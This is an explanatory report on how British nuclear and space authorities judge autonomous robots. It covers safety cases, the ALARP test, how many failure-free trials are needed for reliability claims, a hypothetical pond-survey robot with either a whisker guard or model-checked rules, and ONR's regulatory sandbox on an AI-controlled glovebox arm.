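# How nuclear and space authorities have judged autonomous robots, and what carries over to AI agents

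## How nuclear and space authorities approve a machine

Nuclear sites and spacecraft both need work done in places where people can go only briefly, at great expense or not at all. Robots do much of this work, such as crawling through radioactive ducts, driving across Mars and carrying cargo to a space station. Many nuclear robots are still remote-controlled, with a person steering each movement. An autonomous robot chooses some of its own actions, so whoever allows its use can no longer base that decision on a driver's skill.

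Nuclear and space authorities mostly approve a specific use of a robot, defined by the machine, the task, the place and the operating limits. They rarely certify the robot itself. A crawler that one site has accepted for an empty duct needs a new justification before it enters a duct full of live pipework. An aviation authority, by contrast, grants a type certificate to an airliner design, and airlines may then fly every aircraft built to it.

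Approvals also differ in how binding they are. A regulator's formal decision binds the operator in law, while an agency's internal approval binds only its own projects. A regulatory sandbox, a structured trial discussion of how a new technology might win approval, ends without a binding decision. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) held one with the Environment Agency on two possible uses of AI, which ONR (2024) describes in its policy on AI. An academic proposal, however thorough, has no standing until an operator adopts it and argues for it.

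### Three arrangements

Under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, nobody in Britain may install or operate certain kinds of nuclear installation without a licence from ONR. The licence covers a site and its operator. ONR attaches 36 standard conditions to every licence and has discretion over which conditions safety requires, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing*. Condition 23, the most important for robots, requires the operator to produce an adequate safety case (a structured, evidence-based argument that its operations are safe) and to identify the limits needed for safety. The operator is the dutyholder, the organisation legally responsible for safety, and cannot delegate that responsibility to the firm that built the robot. ONR's inspectors then assess the safety case by sampling it, looking hardest where the risk is high or the technology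 is new.

A space agency works differently, because it usually owns the mission it approves. The US agency NASA pays for a rover, runs it and decides whether it is fit to fly. Review boards examine the design, test results and unsolved problems at set points, from a preliminary design review to a flight readiness review shortly before launch. Since the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, NASA has also kept engineering and safety authorities that report outside the project, so that a manager short of time cannot simply overrule them. Still, most decisions about a rover's software need no approval from outside the agency. That is easier to accept for a rover on Mars, where the agency risks its own spacecraft, than for a robot working beside a crew.

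An agency's rules also apply only within that agency. *Regulating Safety and Security in Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck and Farrell, 2020) reports that discussion at a 2019 workshop on cyber security in space showed that other organisations often disregard the European Space Agency's launch rules and may still launch satellites that do not meet them.

Private launches need a government licence, which in the United States comes from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA mainly assesses the danger to people and property not involved in the flight. It does not vouch for the rocket or for the satellite reaching its orbit. If a licensed rocket blows up and its debris falls inside the area cleared for it, the safety arrangements have worked.

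### Goals, and the test of reasonable practicability

A prescriptive rule sets a specific requirement, such as a speed limit of 0.2 metres a second for a crawler near a storage tank. Under a goal-setting rule, the operator must achieve a required result but can choose how, and must justify that choice. British nuclear law is mostly goal-setting. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) describes the regime as technology neutral and says the same principles apply to AI as to any other technology.

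Nobody has to wait for a rule about a novel robot, but this flexibility creates uncertainty. ONR concedes that people in the industry have preconceived ideas of what a regulator will accept, which can make them too conservative. General goals are also hard to turn into something a computer can check, and there is no equivalent of the highway code for a nuclear cell. Luckcuck and Farrell point out that researchers have translated rules for human drivers and pilots into formal logic and proved that an autonomous system obeys some or all of them.

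The central goal is to reduce risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. An operator must take a further safety measure unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. ONR divides risk into three regions. *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), the consultation draft of the principles ONR's inspectors use, sets the lower limit of the unacceptable region at a yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000 for a worker and 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public. A yearly risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. The ALARP test applies to risks between these levels.

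In practice, few operators put a price on each measure. They usually apply established good practice and standards, then identify the next possible improvement and explain why it is not practicable, according to ONR's *Safety Cases for Autonomous Systems* (2018), a set of slides for a workshop on nuclear robotics. ONR points out in a new policy, described by Wangmo (2026) in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, that good practice is a regulator's concept with no fixed place in law.

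ONR, nuclear operators and academics met at two workshops and, according to Luckcuck and Farrell, found no standard good practice for building autonomous robots in a way that allows robust verification. The first operator to use a new kind of robot therefore has much less precedent to cite than an operator installing a new pump. Where no codes apply to the equipment, the draft principles rely on experience, tests and analysis, so approval depends more on evidence about the particular machine.

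### Defence in depth and the shape of a safety case

Defence in depth means several independent layers of protection, all of which must fail before harm occurs. ONR sets out five levels in the draft: prevent faults by sound design, detect and control abnormal operation, contain the faults designers foresaw, manage severe accidents, and limit the harm from a release. Inspectors prefer protection that needs no power or moving parts, followed by devices that start automatically, then devices that a person must switch on, and finally written procedures.

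For a robot, independence usually begins with separating control, which makes the arm move well, from protection, which stops it at a safety limit. The 2018 slides start with one small computer doing both jobs, then separate them step by step until protection has its own sensors, brakes and electronics, with the electronics being of a different type. ONR admits that this "may be difficult in a robotic system", where space and weight are limited.

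The same slides include a made-up case in which a crane lifts radioactive waste out of an old silo. Hydrogen can collect in the waste, and if the grab digs a crater and frees a large pocket at once, the hydrogen may ignite and break the containment. Ventilation that needs no power keeps hydrogen from building up, and argon, which does not burn, fills the silo during the work. A programmable device limits how deep the grab can go.

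A safety case arranges such facts as claims, arguments and evidence. The top claim is that the operator has reduced the hydrogen risk to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). It depends on narrower claims that there are enough independent defences, that the quality of each matches its importance, and that each one works. The arguments are the reasons why the evidence is enough to support each claim. The evidence is test results, calculations and inspection records, which a reviewer can look up.

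The crane case also ranks the defences. Ventilation is Class 1, the most demanding class, because it is the principal protection and the most reliable. Argon is Class 2, and the depth limiter, which is programmable and the most complex of them, is Class 3. The software therefore needs the least demanding proof, because its safety role is the least important. ONR applies similar reasoning to AI. If conventional measures can control the risk by themselves, the operator only has to show that a failure of the AI could not lead to harm. ONR expects far more explanation of how the AI works when it performs a critical function. In April 2024, no civil nuclear site in Britain was using AI for a critical safety or security function.

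Safety cases can miss fatal hazards. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and 14 servicemen died. Fuel pipes ran close to hot ductwork, a hazard created by the original design and later modifications, and the aircraft's safety cases had not identified it. ONR draws on Charles Haddon-Cave's review of the crash to warn against overlong, bureaucratic safety cases, routine outsourcing of the work, documents that go unused, and arguments that assume their conclusions. Setting out claims and evidence makes gaps easier to find, but someone still has to examine the case critically.

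### Two legs for safety software

Engineers can measure how fast metal parts wear out, but software fails because someone made a mistake in it. Every copy contains the same mistake and will fail on the same input, so a spare computer running the same program does not protect against it. ONR therefore asks for two separate bodies of evidence, which it calls legs.

Production excellence requires developers to follow recognised standards, have a working quality system, and test every function against the specification. For independent confidence-building, a team with no tie to the supplier checks the finished software, preferably by different methods. The team might use static analysis, which examines code without running it, or statistical testing on inputs typical of real use. For the crane's depth limiter, ONR lists an auditable development trail under production excellence. Under confidence-building,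 it lists static analysis of the source code and independent tests that reveal no dangerous failure.

A careful process and a check of the product each cover a weakness in the other. The process reduces the number of mistakes but doesn't show that none remain, and the check can miss a fault that a sound specification would have prevented.

Machine learning complicates both the review of the development process and the independent assessment. A learned system's behaviour comes largely from its training data, so a sound process must include how the developers chose and labelled that data. The independent team can read a neural network's source code and still learn little about why it mistook a pipe for a shadow. ONR's *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), a study the regulator commissioned, found that the principles were strong but that the supporting guidance needed interpretation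 before anyone could apply it meaningfully to such systems. The study mostly assumed a frozen model, one that no longer learns once it is in use, because a system that keeps learning can drift into unsafe behaviour after its approval.

### Proof, model checking and degrees of autonomy

Formal verification is mathematical proof, or exhaustive checking, that a program or a model of it has a stated property. For example, a few lines of code might receive a requested speed and pass on either that speed or 0.5 metres a second, whichever is lower. A tester can try a thousand requests, but a proof shows that no request can produce a speed above 0.5, because the lower of 0.5 and any other number is at most 0.5.

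Model checking is formal verification that explores every reachable state of a system's model or code. For example, a robot might leave a radioactive cell through a chamber with two doors that must never be open together. Each door's controller checks that the other door is shut before opening its own. Each door can be shut, cleared to open, or open, which makes nine combinations for the pair. A model checker tries every order of events and finds the failure, in which both controllers check while both doors are shut, both get clearance, and both doors open. Testers might never see this failure, because it happens only when the two requests arrive almost together. The designer can prevent it by making each controller claim a single shared permit before it checks and hold that permit until its door is shut again. Only five combinations are then reachable, and none has both doors open.

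Either result holds only for what the engineers included in their model. For example, it doesn't cover a door sensor that sticks at "shut" unless they modeled that fault.

A robot's degree of autonomy describes how many decisions it makes in place of a person. At the lowest degree, an operator steers a duct-inspection crawler with a joystick. At the next, the crawler plans a route and waits for the operator to accept it. Further up, it sets off by itself while the operator watches with a stop button. At the highest, nobody watches, and the crawler reports when it has finished. The safety argument changes at every step, even if the hardware stays the same. A watching operator counts as protection only if they have enough information and time to act, and ONR expects designers to allow for both.

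One of the nuclear workshops applied this approach to four real or proposed machines, two laser cutters and two for remote handling or maintenance. Participants examined the hazards of each machine as it stood, and then as if it were autonomous. According to Luckcuck and Farrell, participants across the workshops also noticed that when a robot breaks down, a person may have to go back into the place it was meant to keep people out of. Reliability therefore affects safety even when a robot stops without causing harm.

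### How many failure-free tests are enough

Suppose a robot must succeed at least 90% of the time. How many trials in a row must it pass before the results count as evidence that it meets that requirement?

Let r be the reliability that the operator wants to show and n the number of trials. A robot whose true reliability is exactly r passes all n with probability r × r × … × r, or rⁿ, and a worse robot does so less often. Let a be the chance of being fooled that the reviewers will tolerate; for 95% confidence, a is 0.05. They need

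rⁿ ≤ a.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(r) ≤ ln(a). Since ln(r) is negative, dividing by it reverses the sign:

n ≥ ln(a) / ln(r).

To show 90% reliability at 95% confidence, the robot needs 29 trials without a failure, because ln(0.05) / ln(0.9) is 28.4. A robot that succeeds only 90% of the time would get through all 29 about 4.7% of the time. The 95% describes the test, not the chance that this robot is good enough, which would also depend on what the reviewers knew beforehand. A plan that allows one failure needs 46 trials, so a team whose robot fails once may not just run one more.

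The numbers rise steeply. The table applies the formula to the reliability bands that ONR gives for protective equipment.

| Class | Example | Failures per demand | Failure-free trials at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Emergency lighting | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 29 to 299 |
| 2 | Backup reactor cooling | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 299 to 2,995 |
| 1 | Primary reactor shutdown | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 2,995 to 299,572 |

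US launch rules require the system that destroys a stray rocket to be 99.9% reliable, at 95% confidence. Showing this by trials alone would take 2,995 rocket-destroying trials. Nobody runs that many, so at this level of reliability, analysis and component tests have to supply much of the evidence.

Layers of defence can also reduce the testing needed. Two protective systems that each fail once in 100 demands will fail together once in 10,000, provided that their failures are independent. Testing each system to its own target takes 299 trials, whereas testing a single system to the combined target would take 29,956. Two copies of the same program share their mistakes, so their failures are not independent and their failure rates cannot be multiplied in this way.

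The formula rests on assumptions that are easy to break. The trials must be independent, and sending the same software down the same corridor 29 times is closer to one trial than to 29. They must also represent real use, including the dust, poor light and odd objects at the actual site. The robot must stay the same, so a software update in principle restarts the count. Someone must also notice every failure. Learned vision systems make representative testing especially hard because, as a study commissioned by ONR illustrates, a classifier may be right on two similar images and wrong on one that falls between them.

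### The 2026 revision of ONR's principles

ONR is rewriting its Safety Assessment Principles, last issued as a new edition in 2014. It announced the review in September 2025 (ONR, 2025). Innovation News Network's *Reforming nuclear regulation* (2026) reports that in November 2025 a government taskforce found nuclear regulation more process-heavy than the risks warranted. ONR had planned to publish the new principles in summer 2026, but instead it opened a consultation on a draft on 27 July. ONR's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026) gave December as the date for the final version. That version still seemed to be unpublished in the first days of December, so the wording here comes from the draft and may change.

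The draft is much shorter than the 2014 edition. It raises several of the radiation doses below which inspectors stop asking for improvements. For people off site in normal operation, for example, the dose rises from 0.02 to 0.1 millisieverts a year. ONR (2026) intends to update this risk framework again once a government panel has reported on what level of nuclear risk is tolerable. The draft also replaces the term "computer-based safety systems" with "programmable safety systems", which also covers chips with configurable logic. It keeps both legs under plainer names, a good production approach and independent assessment, but gives less detail about what the independent team should do.

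Under the draft, an operator that uses AI to produce part of a safety case should check that the result is fit for purpose and tell the reader where AI substantially influenced the content or analysis. ONR itself used AI, under human oversight, in drafting the new principles.

Other parts of the draft don't mention AI controllers but are relevant to them. Safety systems should avoid complexity, and when they fail they should default to a safe state, such as stopped with the power off. Their logic and data should be changeable only through secured, strictly controlled maintenance. Read literally, this last provision would exclude a model that keeps learning in service from any safety system, but an operator could still argue for a model that no longer learns.

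## A pond survey robot with a separate guard or with proved software

Nuclear sites store spent reactor fuel in ponds more than ten metres deep, where the water cools the fuel and shields people from its radiation. In older ponds, sediment can hide much of what lies on the bottom, so an operator needs a map before cleaning one out. *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments* (Anderson and Dennis, 2023) describes a safety case for a hypothetical autonomous robot that would map a pond. The robot loosely resembles Lilypad, a real surface craft. The safety case is an academic proposal, with blanks where an operator would insert its own documents. ONR and Sellafield Ltd, which runs Britain's largest nuclear site, commented on the safety case, but neither approved it.

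It offers two ways to stop the robot from hitting things. In Method 1, a simple device outside the controller cuts the power. In Method 2, the controller steers away from obstacles, and much of the safety argument depends on a proof about the controller's software.

### From a list of hazards to one collision

The argument starts with whether to use a robot at all. The main page of the online safety case is Autonomy and Verification's *Argument A1.2 Robot is adequately safe (tolerable and ALARP) to operate*, from a University of Manchester research group. According to that page, a camera hanging from a crane could not do the survey alone because of sediment. The robot would add sonar and laser ranging, and its operator could spend less time near the radiation by leaving the pondside. A good map would also shorten the clean-up, because workers could go straight to the places that matter.

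Using the robot also carries risks. A first deployment may produce poor data, and a robot that breaks down may become radioactive waste itself. Its propellers could throw water up to a metre beyond the edge of the pond. It could also strike the pond wall and let water out, though a crane's grab working without a survey could do similar damage and would spend longer in the pond.

Anderson and Dennis then list hazards including splashing, collision, a robot that breaks down and cannot be retrieved, and a hydrogen explosion at the surface. They analyse only collision. They start by assuming that the worst collision would give a nearby worker a dose below 2 millisieverts and the public none, because only water from the top five centimetres would escape and a containment wall around the pond would catch it. The legal limit for a radiation worker in Britain is 20 millisieverts a year.

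Much of the case depends on that dose, which puts the protection in Class 3, the least demanding class. A much higher dose would require a more demanding class. Anderson and Dennis based the dose on general experience of ponds and expect a real operator to use experience of its own site. They also advise against adding protection merely because a machine is autonomous. If the hazard analysis shows that a collision would do little harm, autonomous control doesn't increase that harm.

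### Whiskers that cut the power

Method 1 is a guard, a simple protective device separate from the robot's controller. When one of the flexible whiskers around the robot touches something, it presses a microswitch, which opens a relay and cuts power to the propellers. The Autonomy and Verification group specifies that the guard must have no programmable parts. The guard shares a power supply with the controller, but if the power to either fails, the propellers stop, which is the safe state.

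The robot keeps drifting after its propellers stop, so the operator must also show that any collision while it drifts would be too weak to cause harm. The guard is simple enough for engineers to test every function and calculate its failure rate from the known failure rates of its switches and relays.

The safety case assumes that, without protection, the robot would have up to four dangerous failures a year, two leading to collisions and two to splashes, and that the guard would fail once in 10,000 demands. Together, these rates give four accidents in 10,000 years, or one every 2,500 years. The Autonomy and Verification group concedes that the guard's assumed failure rate would be hard to achieve, even with top-grade switches and relays in an arrangement where any one of four can cut the power. If a reviewer challenged the rate, the group would add a short-range analogue sonar that also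 cuts the power.

The figure also fits poorly with the equipment's class, because a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 belongs in Class 1. Showing that rate by testing alone would take almost 30,000 failure-free trials. A guard at the better end of Class 3, failing once in 100 demands, would let through one accident every 25 years. An operator might well persuade ONR that this is tolerable for a dose below 2 millisieverts, but the argument in the safety case is different.

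Even a good guard should rarely have to act. Frequent use wears out its parts, and an operator who loses an hour to every false stop will be tempted to disable it. The guard also can only stop the robot, not steer it around a fuel rack to continue the survey. The ordinary controller therefore still has to avoid most obstacles, although the safety case relies on it very little.

### A controller made of rules

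Method 2 would let the robot take evasive action. The robot's controller is a set of rules, each with a condition and an action. For example, if there is an obstacle ahead, a rule might make the robot keep one propeller turning and reverse the other, so that it swings away. The controller reads the sensors, picks a rule whose condition holds, carries out the action, then repeats.

Because people wrote the rules and their conditions, a model checker can explore every combination. Anderson and Dennis propose software from MCAPL, an academic toolkit that uses a program model checker. This checker runs the program's actual code to find each next state, while many others work on a separate description that may differ from the program. Engineers still have to describe the robot's surroundings to the checker.

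The number of states limits how much the rules can do. The Autonomy and Verification group warns that checking more than 100,000 states could take over 24 hours, and puts the practical limit at about 16 events and actions in total. That limit makes sense if each added event or action doubles the number of states, since 16 would give 65,536 states and 17 would give 131,072. The page's own formula, which squares the total, would give only 256 states for 16 and looks like a mistake. The method therefore suits a few high-level choices, such as whether to turn or stop, but not tasks like recognising a fuel rack in a murky picture.

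### Two sensors and one vote

The controller receives obstacle reports from two sources. One is an image classifier, a machine-learning program that identifies objects in camera pictures. The other is a conventional collision sensor, which uses ultrasound or laser ranging. The robot takes evasive action if either one reports an obstacle, an arrangement engineers call a one-out-of-two vote.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the collision sensor misses 1% of obstacles and the classifier misses 10%. If their errors are independent, both miss the same obstacle 1% × 10% = 0.1% of the time. Suppose also that in clear water the sensor gives a false alarm in 1% of checks and the classifier in 5%. Either alarm interrupts the survey, so the combined false-alarm rate is 1% + 5% − (1% × 5%) = 5.95%.

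| Arrangement | Obstacles missed out of 10,000 | False alarms in 10,000 checks of clear water |
|---|---|---|
| Collision sensor alone | 100 | 100 |
| Image classifier alone | 1,000 | 500 |
| One-out-of-two vote, independent errors | 10 | 595 |
| One-out-of-two vote, with 50 misses from a shared cause | about 55 | 595 |

In the last row, each device misses as many obstacles as before, but both miss the same 50, perhaps because a cloud of sediment blocks both the camera and the laser. The vote cannot help with those 50. Both devices also miss about five more obstacles by chance, so the second device provides only about half the benefit it did before.

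The safety case does not rely on that benefit. Anderson and Dennis judge that nobody can yet place a safety claim on a machine-learning classifier. Its developers cannot specify the conditions under which it will recognise a submerged pipe, and a test on pictures from one pond is weak evidence of how it will perform in another with different light and silt. The classifier also accounts for most of the robot's assumed rate of four dangerous failures a year.

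So the collision sensor has to meet the target by itself, and the Autonomy and Verification group calls the classifier "an unclaimed support". In the example, the operator would assume 100 missed obstacles rather than 10. The classifier cannot cancel the sensor's warning by failing to detect an obstacle, because the robot responds to a warning from either one. But a false warning from the classifier can still make the robot swerve unnecessarily.

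Electrical isolation keeps a fault in the classifier from spreading to the rest of the protection. The rule-based program has no separate backup. Runtime monitors, programs that watch it for unsafe decisions, use the same sensors, and there is no second decision-maker of a different design. The Autonomy and Verification group says it relies on formal verification to provide enough of a claim.

### Why the guard came first

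Anderson and Dennis were reasonably certain that an operator could use the whiskers at once. They thought the rule-based controller was feasible in the medium term, and attributed the delay more to the tools than to the method. MCAPL is academic software that depends on Java, whereas a safety system would preferably use a language and operating system made for safety-critical work. They also knew of no program model checker that could handle time limits. Model checking could show that the robot turns away from an obstacle, but not that it does so soon enough. They suggested a separate timer that triggers a default safe action, such as a complete stop, if the controller is too slow.

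The estimated accident rate is also lower with the guard. For the design without the guard, the safety case allows 1 failure in 10,000 for the collision sensor and the same for the decision software, and cautiously rounds the total up to 3 in 10,000. With four dangerous failures a year, that gives an accident about every 830 years, three times as often as with the guard. The software figure was inferred from careful development rather than measured, so the true gap could be wider or narrower.

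If the dose could exceed 2 millisieverts, the Autonomy and Verification group would add the power-cutting timer, the whiskers, or both. They also accept that ONR might want the whiskers at a lower dose. A ring of whiskers is cheap, so an operator would struggle to justify leaving it out under the ALARP test. Proved software might therefore never replace the guard on this robot, and its main benefit would be fewer interruptions to the survey.

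Better tools may be arriving for conventional control software. In *Extending the State of the Art for the use of Formal Methods* (O'Halloran, Moffat and colleagues, 2025), professional software engineers used commercially supported tools to take a published test problem from requirements in structured English to code, with automatic and independent verification. This addresses the complaint about academic software, but not for a robot that chooses its own actions.

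### A white paper and a proposal in three layers

Anderson and Dennis built on an earlier white paper from RAIN, a British research hub for robotics and AI in the nuclear industry. Three ONR staff members, Steve Frost, Andy White and Doug Styles, wrote the white paper with three academics (Luckcuck, 2022, *Developing Guidelines for Autonomous Systems in Hazardous Environments*). Luckcuck, its first author, presents the white paper as a basis for further consultation and discussion, and it has no regulatory force.

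RAIN's *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use* (2021) advises developers not to connect a machine-learning classifier directly to a robot's motors. Instead, a "governor" that engineers can analyse more easily should first check the classifier's output. In the pond robot, the rules and the collision sensor act as the governor. The white paper also recommends putting the strongest checks on the parts whose failure matters most, so that developers can prove the robot's main decisions without proving everything else.

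It recommends combining proof, simulation and physical tests, because each has a different weakness. Proof may depend on a simplified model, while physical tests are realistic but can cover only a few situations. Simulation lies between them and can be useful even when it is rough. RAIN cites a field test that found 33 bugs in a robot, and a low-fidelity simulation reproduced all but one of them. Checks should continue while the robot works, to catch differences between the designers' assumptions and the real site. Developers should also define each task, trace every requirement to the finished system, and look for ethical hazards, such as a robot whose data collection turns into surveillance of the workers.

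In *Can we use autonomous robotic systems in hazardous environments?* (2022), three of the same authors, Fisher, Dennis and Luckcuck, accept that strong mathematical analysis may be impossible for image classification. But they consider strong verification possible and essential for high-level choices about what a robot does.

Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a framework for certification of reliable autonomous systems*, similarly propose dividing the whole machine into three layers. A regulator could ask for different evidence about each. The reactive layer handles immediate control, such as holding the pond robot on course. The rule-based layer follows explicit instructions, such as keeping a certain distance from the wall. The principle-based layer covers cases where rules conflict or no rule applies, and might rank a worker's safety above the robot's survival.

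The lower layers fit existing methods best. Engineers can test a steering loop and analyse its equations, and they can model-check a set of rules. At the top layer, someone must first decide which principles should prevail, which is not an engineering question. Fisher and colleagues add that a certifier sometimes needs to know why a system acted, such as whether a car sped because it had the wrong speed limit on record or because it was avoiding a crash. A pond robot that only turns or stops hardly needs the top layer, which is one reason nuclear inspection is a good first use for verified rules.

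### Safe-ROS, and a proof that a robot stops

Two projects from 2025 adopted parts of Method 2. In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) built a working prototype on the Scout Mini, a four-wheeled commercial robot. Ordinary navigation software drives it between inspection points. A separate rule-based program reads the laser scanner and orders a stop when anything comes within five centimetres. A relay program passes speed commands from the navigation software to the wheels, or replaces them with zero after a stop order.

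The safety program has only one rule. The team proved that it satisfies the formula

G (too_close → F stopped),

where G means "at all times" and F means "at some later time". Whenever the program registers an obstacle as too close, it will eventually register the robot as stopped. They then rewrote the logic of the relay in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof tool. There they proved that a stop order always produces zero speed and that other commands pass through unchanged.

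Both proofs have limits. "Eventually" sets no deadline, and a robot moving at half a metre a second covers five centimetres in a tenth of a second. The program also records the robot as stopped right after sending the stop order, whether or not the wheels have stopped. The relay on the robot is written in Python, so the second proof applies to a translation of it.

The team tested some of this. In a simulated nuclear waste store, the robot came too close to objects so often that they had to adjust the navigation software, and the safety program still had to intervene several times afterwards. In a laboratory with cones and barrels, the team moved obstacles from their mapped positions, sometimes while the robot was driving, and it stopped every time. They do not report the number of runs, so the results cannot support a reliability figure.

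The prototype also lacks the separation between navigation and safety that would be expected at a nuclear site. The two share a laser scanner and a computer, so one fault could disable both. Benjumea and colleagues describe this as a shortcut for a proof of concept and would use separate processors and sensors in a final version. They also acknowledge that a simple hardware cut-off could do everything their safety program does now, but they hope to add behaviour that such a device could not perform, such as driving back to a door.

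### A radiation patrol in a model

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical robot that visits four points in a nuclear store and measures radiation at each. A safety program, the wrapper, supervises the robot in three modes. In Patrol, the robot drives at full speed. A raised reading switches it to Caution, which slows it down, and a critical reading switches it to Emergency Retrieval, which stops it. Outside Patrol, the wrapper blocks the operator's commands so that nobody can hastily override it.

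A model checker explored all 209 states in a diagram of the wrapper's design, rather than its code. It confirmed that the design never reaches a deadlock, in which no further step is possible, and that it always responds to the same events in the same way. The team repeated the check with time included, which Anderson and Dennis could not do with tools that run the actual code.

A second model added probabilities. The team assumed a 1% risk of entering a forbidden zone on every move, and otherwise a 2% chance of a critical reading and an 8% chance of a raised one. With these inputs, a robot that makes all four moves has about a 96% chance (0.99⁴) of staying out of the forbidden zones. Each move at full speed uses 20% of the battery's charge, so the robot reaches its last point with 20% left, but the model abandons any unfinished mission below 30%. A designer would want to know this before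 building the robot. None of these figures measures how a real robot would perform.

The study's most practical product is a plug-in that reruns this second analysis whenever someone edits the properties under test, then rewrites the matching part of the safety case. That could help after a software update, when the old safety argument may no longer apply. Abeywickrama and colleagues built only the design-stage part of the system and left for future work the monitors that would reopen a claim when the robot breaks an assumption in operation.

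Method 2 still lacks a proof that a real machine can steer safely around an obstacle, the ability that was supposed to make the method better than whiskers. Safe-ROS has running code but no proof about timing, and the patrol study covers timing but has no robot. Safe-ROS also uses the same academic toolkit, and its developers say that nuclear operators or regulators would have to accept the tools before any practical use. In June 2026, *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) still described the assurance of autonomous systems as unresolved.

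### Outside the model

Proof has a more basic limit that better tools would not remove. It relates a higher-level formal description to a lower-level one, according to *assurance cases*, from the Californian research institute SRI. Other evidence must show that the lower-level description matches the real system, that the higher-level one captures what people meant, and that the verified version is the one in use.

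The pond robot's safety case includes some of that evidence. The Autonomy and Verification group describes how engineers translate the requirements by hand from structured English into a form the checker can use, and how reviewers compare the result with a coding standard. If the engineers mistranslate a requirement, the checker could correctly prove the wrong property. Checking only part of a system can also miss errors. NASA's Remote Agent, a spacecraft controller, deadlocked in flight although researchers had model-checked another part of it.

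The pond has conditions that none of the rules cover. Silt may coat the ultrasonic sensor, a loose cable may lie too low for the laser to detect, and a current may carry the robot into the wall after it has correctly decided to turn. In each case the robot hits something even though the controller behaves exactly as proved. Stopping the robot doesn't solve every problem either. In the patrol study, Emergency Retrieval leaves the robot where the radiation is highest until someone recovers it, possibly in person. An operator would have to test the sensors in realistic water, measure how the robot drifts, and plan its recovery before ONR could rely much on the proof.

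## An AI-driven robotic glovebox before the British regulator

A glovebox is a sealed cabinet with long gloves fixed into its walls, so a technician can handle radioactive material without touching it. Punctured gloves have left some workers with lifetime radiation doses, according to *Robot Assisted Glovebox Teleoperation for Nuclear Industry*. A robotic arm inside the box could handle the material instead.

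In 2023 ONR and the Environment Agency, which regulates radioactive substances in England, used an AI-controlled arm as one of two test cases in a regulatory sandbox. The arm was a harder problem than the pond robot because the AI would direct a machine that might be strong enough to break the barrier protecting people. Nobody had applied to operate the arm, and the sandbox could not have given permission. The final report, *Pilot of a regulatory sandbox on artificial intelligence in the nuclear sector*, states that the findings are "not formal regulatory positions".

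### A problem statement and a mock safety case

The idea came from a panel of AI experts that ONR and a nuclear skills centre first convened in March 2022. The panel thought a specific machine would be more useful than a discussion of AI in general. It scored several proposals and chose two, the glovebox and a software tool to help find defects in plant components. The government contributed £170,950, according to ONR's *Outcomes of nuclear AI regulatory sandbox pilot published* (2023). An industry forum paid Adelard, a safety consultancy, to write mock safety cases and help run the workshops.

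The regulators first planned three workshops to examine each safety case in increasing detail. After talking to the panel, they realised that under this plan serious problems might emerge only near the end of an eight-month project. They switched to a broad "sprint" workshop to find the hardest questions, followed by "deep dives" into each one. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, which had run sandboxes for three years, warned them to expect many proposals to fail.

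The glovebox proposal originally involved AI that would "optimise robotic movements". Participants in the sprint found this too vague, and too simple to teach them much, so they rewrote it. In the new version, robotic arms, which may hold tools, process highly radioactive material. Technicians currently do this work by hand. The main hazards are a leak and harm to the operator. The AI could either push back through the controls to prevent a collision while a person steers the arms remotely, or carry out a whole task while a person supervises from a distance.

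Adelard's mock safety case started from the claim that the system is acceptably safe, secure and environmentally sound. An operator would have to show that the requirements were well enough defined, that meeting them would make the system acceptable, and that the system met them now and would continue to. A pump would stop meeting its requirements mostly because of wear, but a learned controller can also get worse because its surroundings have changed, even if every part still works.

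During the sprint, participants posted their concerns on a shared board. They asked whether the arm had a safe state, whether the box could withstand the arm's greatest force, and how to dispose of the AI system afterwards. One note raised criticality, an accidental nuclear chain reaction. The arm might make one more likely if it was strong enough to change the shape of the material, or if it brought in a substance that slows neutrons. Participants also listed benefits, which were lower radiation doses, round-the-clock work and less waste from protective clothing.

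Nuclear site operators, inspectors and contractors took part in the workshops. Groups of about 15 people worked best. The regulators thanked Sellafield Ltd, EDF Energy, Rolls-Royce, five British universities and the American and Canadian nuclear regulators for contributing. Up to 60 people came to the closing event, according to ONR's *End-of-project dissemination event for AI regulatory sandboxing pilot* (2023).

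The sprint produced four topics for the glovebox: whether to put a reliability figure on the AI, how to design the system around it, how people and AI should share the work, and how to control later changes. The topics for the defect-finding software were very different, which participants took as a reason to regulate AI through general principles instead of detailed rules.

### No reliability figure for the AI

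The deep-dive group concluded that nobody could yet quantify the reliability of an AI component. Earlier attempts to give AI a safety integrity level, a standard grade for how rarely a safety function may fail, had not succeeded. Participants also feared that a number could encourage the wrong behaviour, for example by leading an operator with an impressive figure for the AI to spend less on protection around it.

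Rigorous tests would still be essential, but the group doubted that they could support a reliability claim by themselves. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a study for ONR, gives one reason: developers generally lack a specification of how a learned system should behave, so testers have no complete list of behaviour to test against. AI also makes it harder to establish both legs of ONR's usual case for software, good production practice and independent assessment. In *Assurance Cases Past, Present and Future*, a set of Adelard slides, Stroud (2026) asks what would count as good practice in producing an AI system, and whether independent assessors can do more than feed it inputs and watch the outputs.

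Where an AI failure could do serious harm, ONR and the Environment Agency's report therefore recommends setting the probability of that failure to 1, so the rest of the system must meet the whole safety target. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the arm may breach the box in no more than 1 task in 10,000. If the operator could claim that the AI makes a dangerous movement in only 1 task in 100, protection that fails once in 100 demands would be enough. With the AI's probability of failure set to 1, the protection may fail only once in 10,000 demands, which would take about 100 times as many failure-free trials to show.

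This is stricter than the treatment of the pond robot, which Anderson and Dennis assumed would fail dangerously only four times a year. An operator who followed the sandbox finding could not make a similar assumption about the AI.

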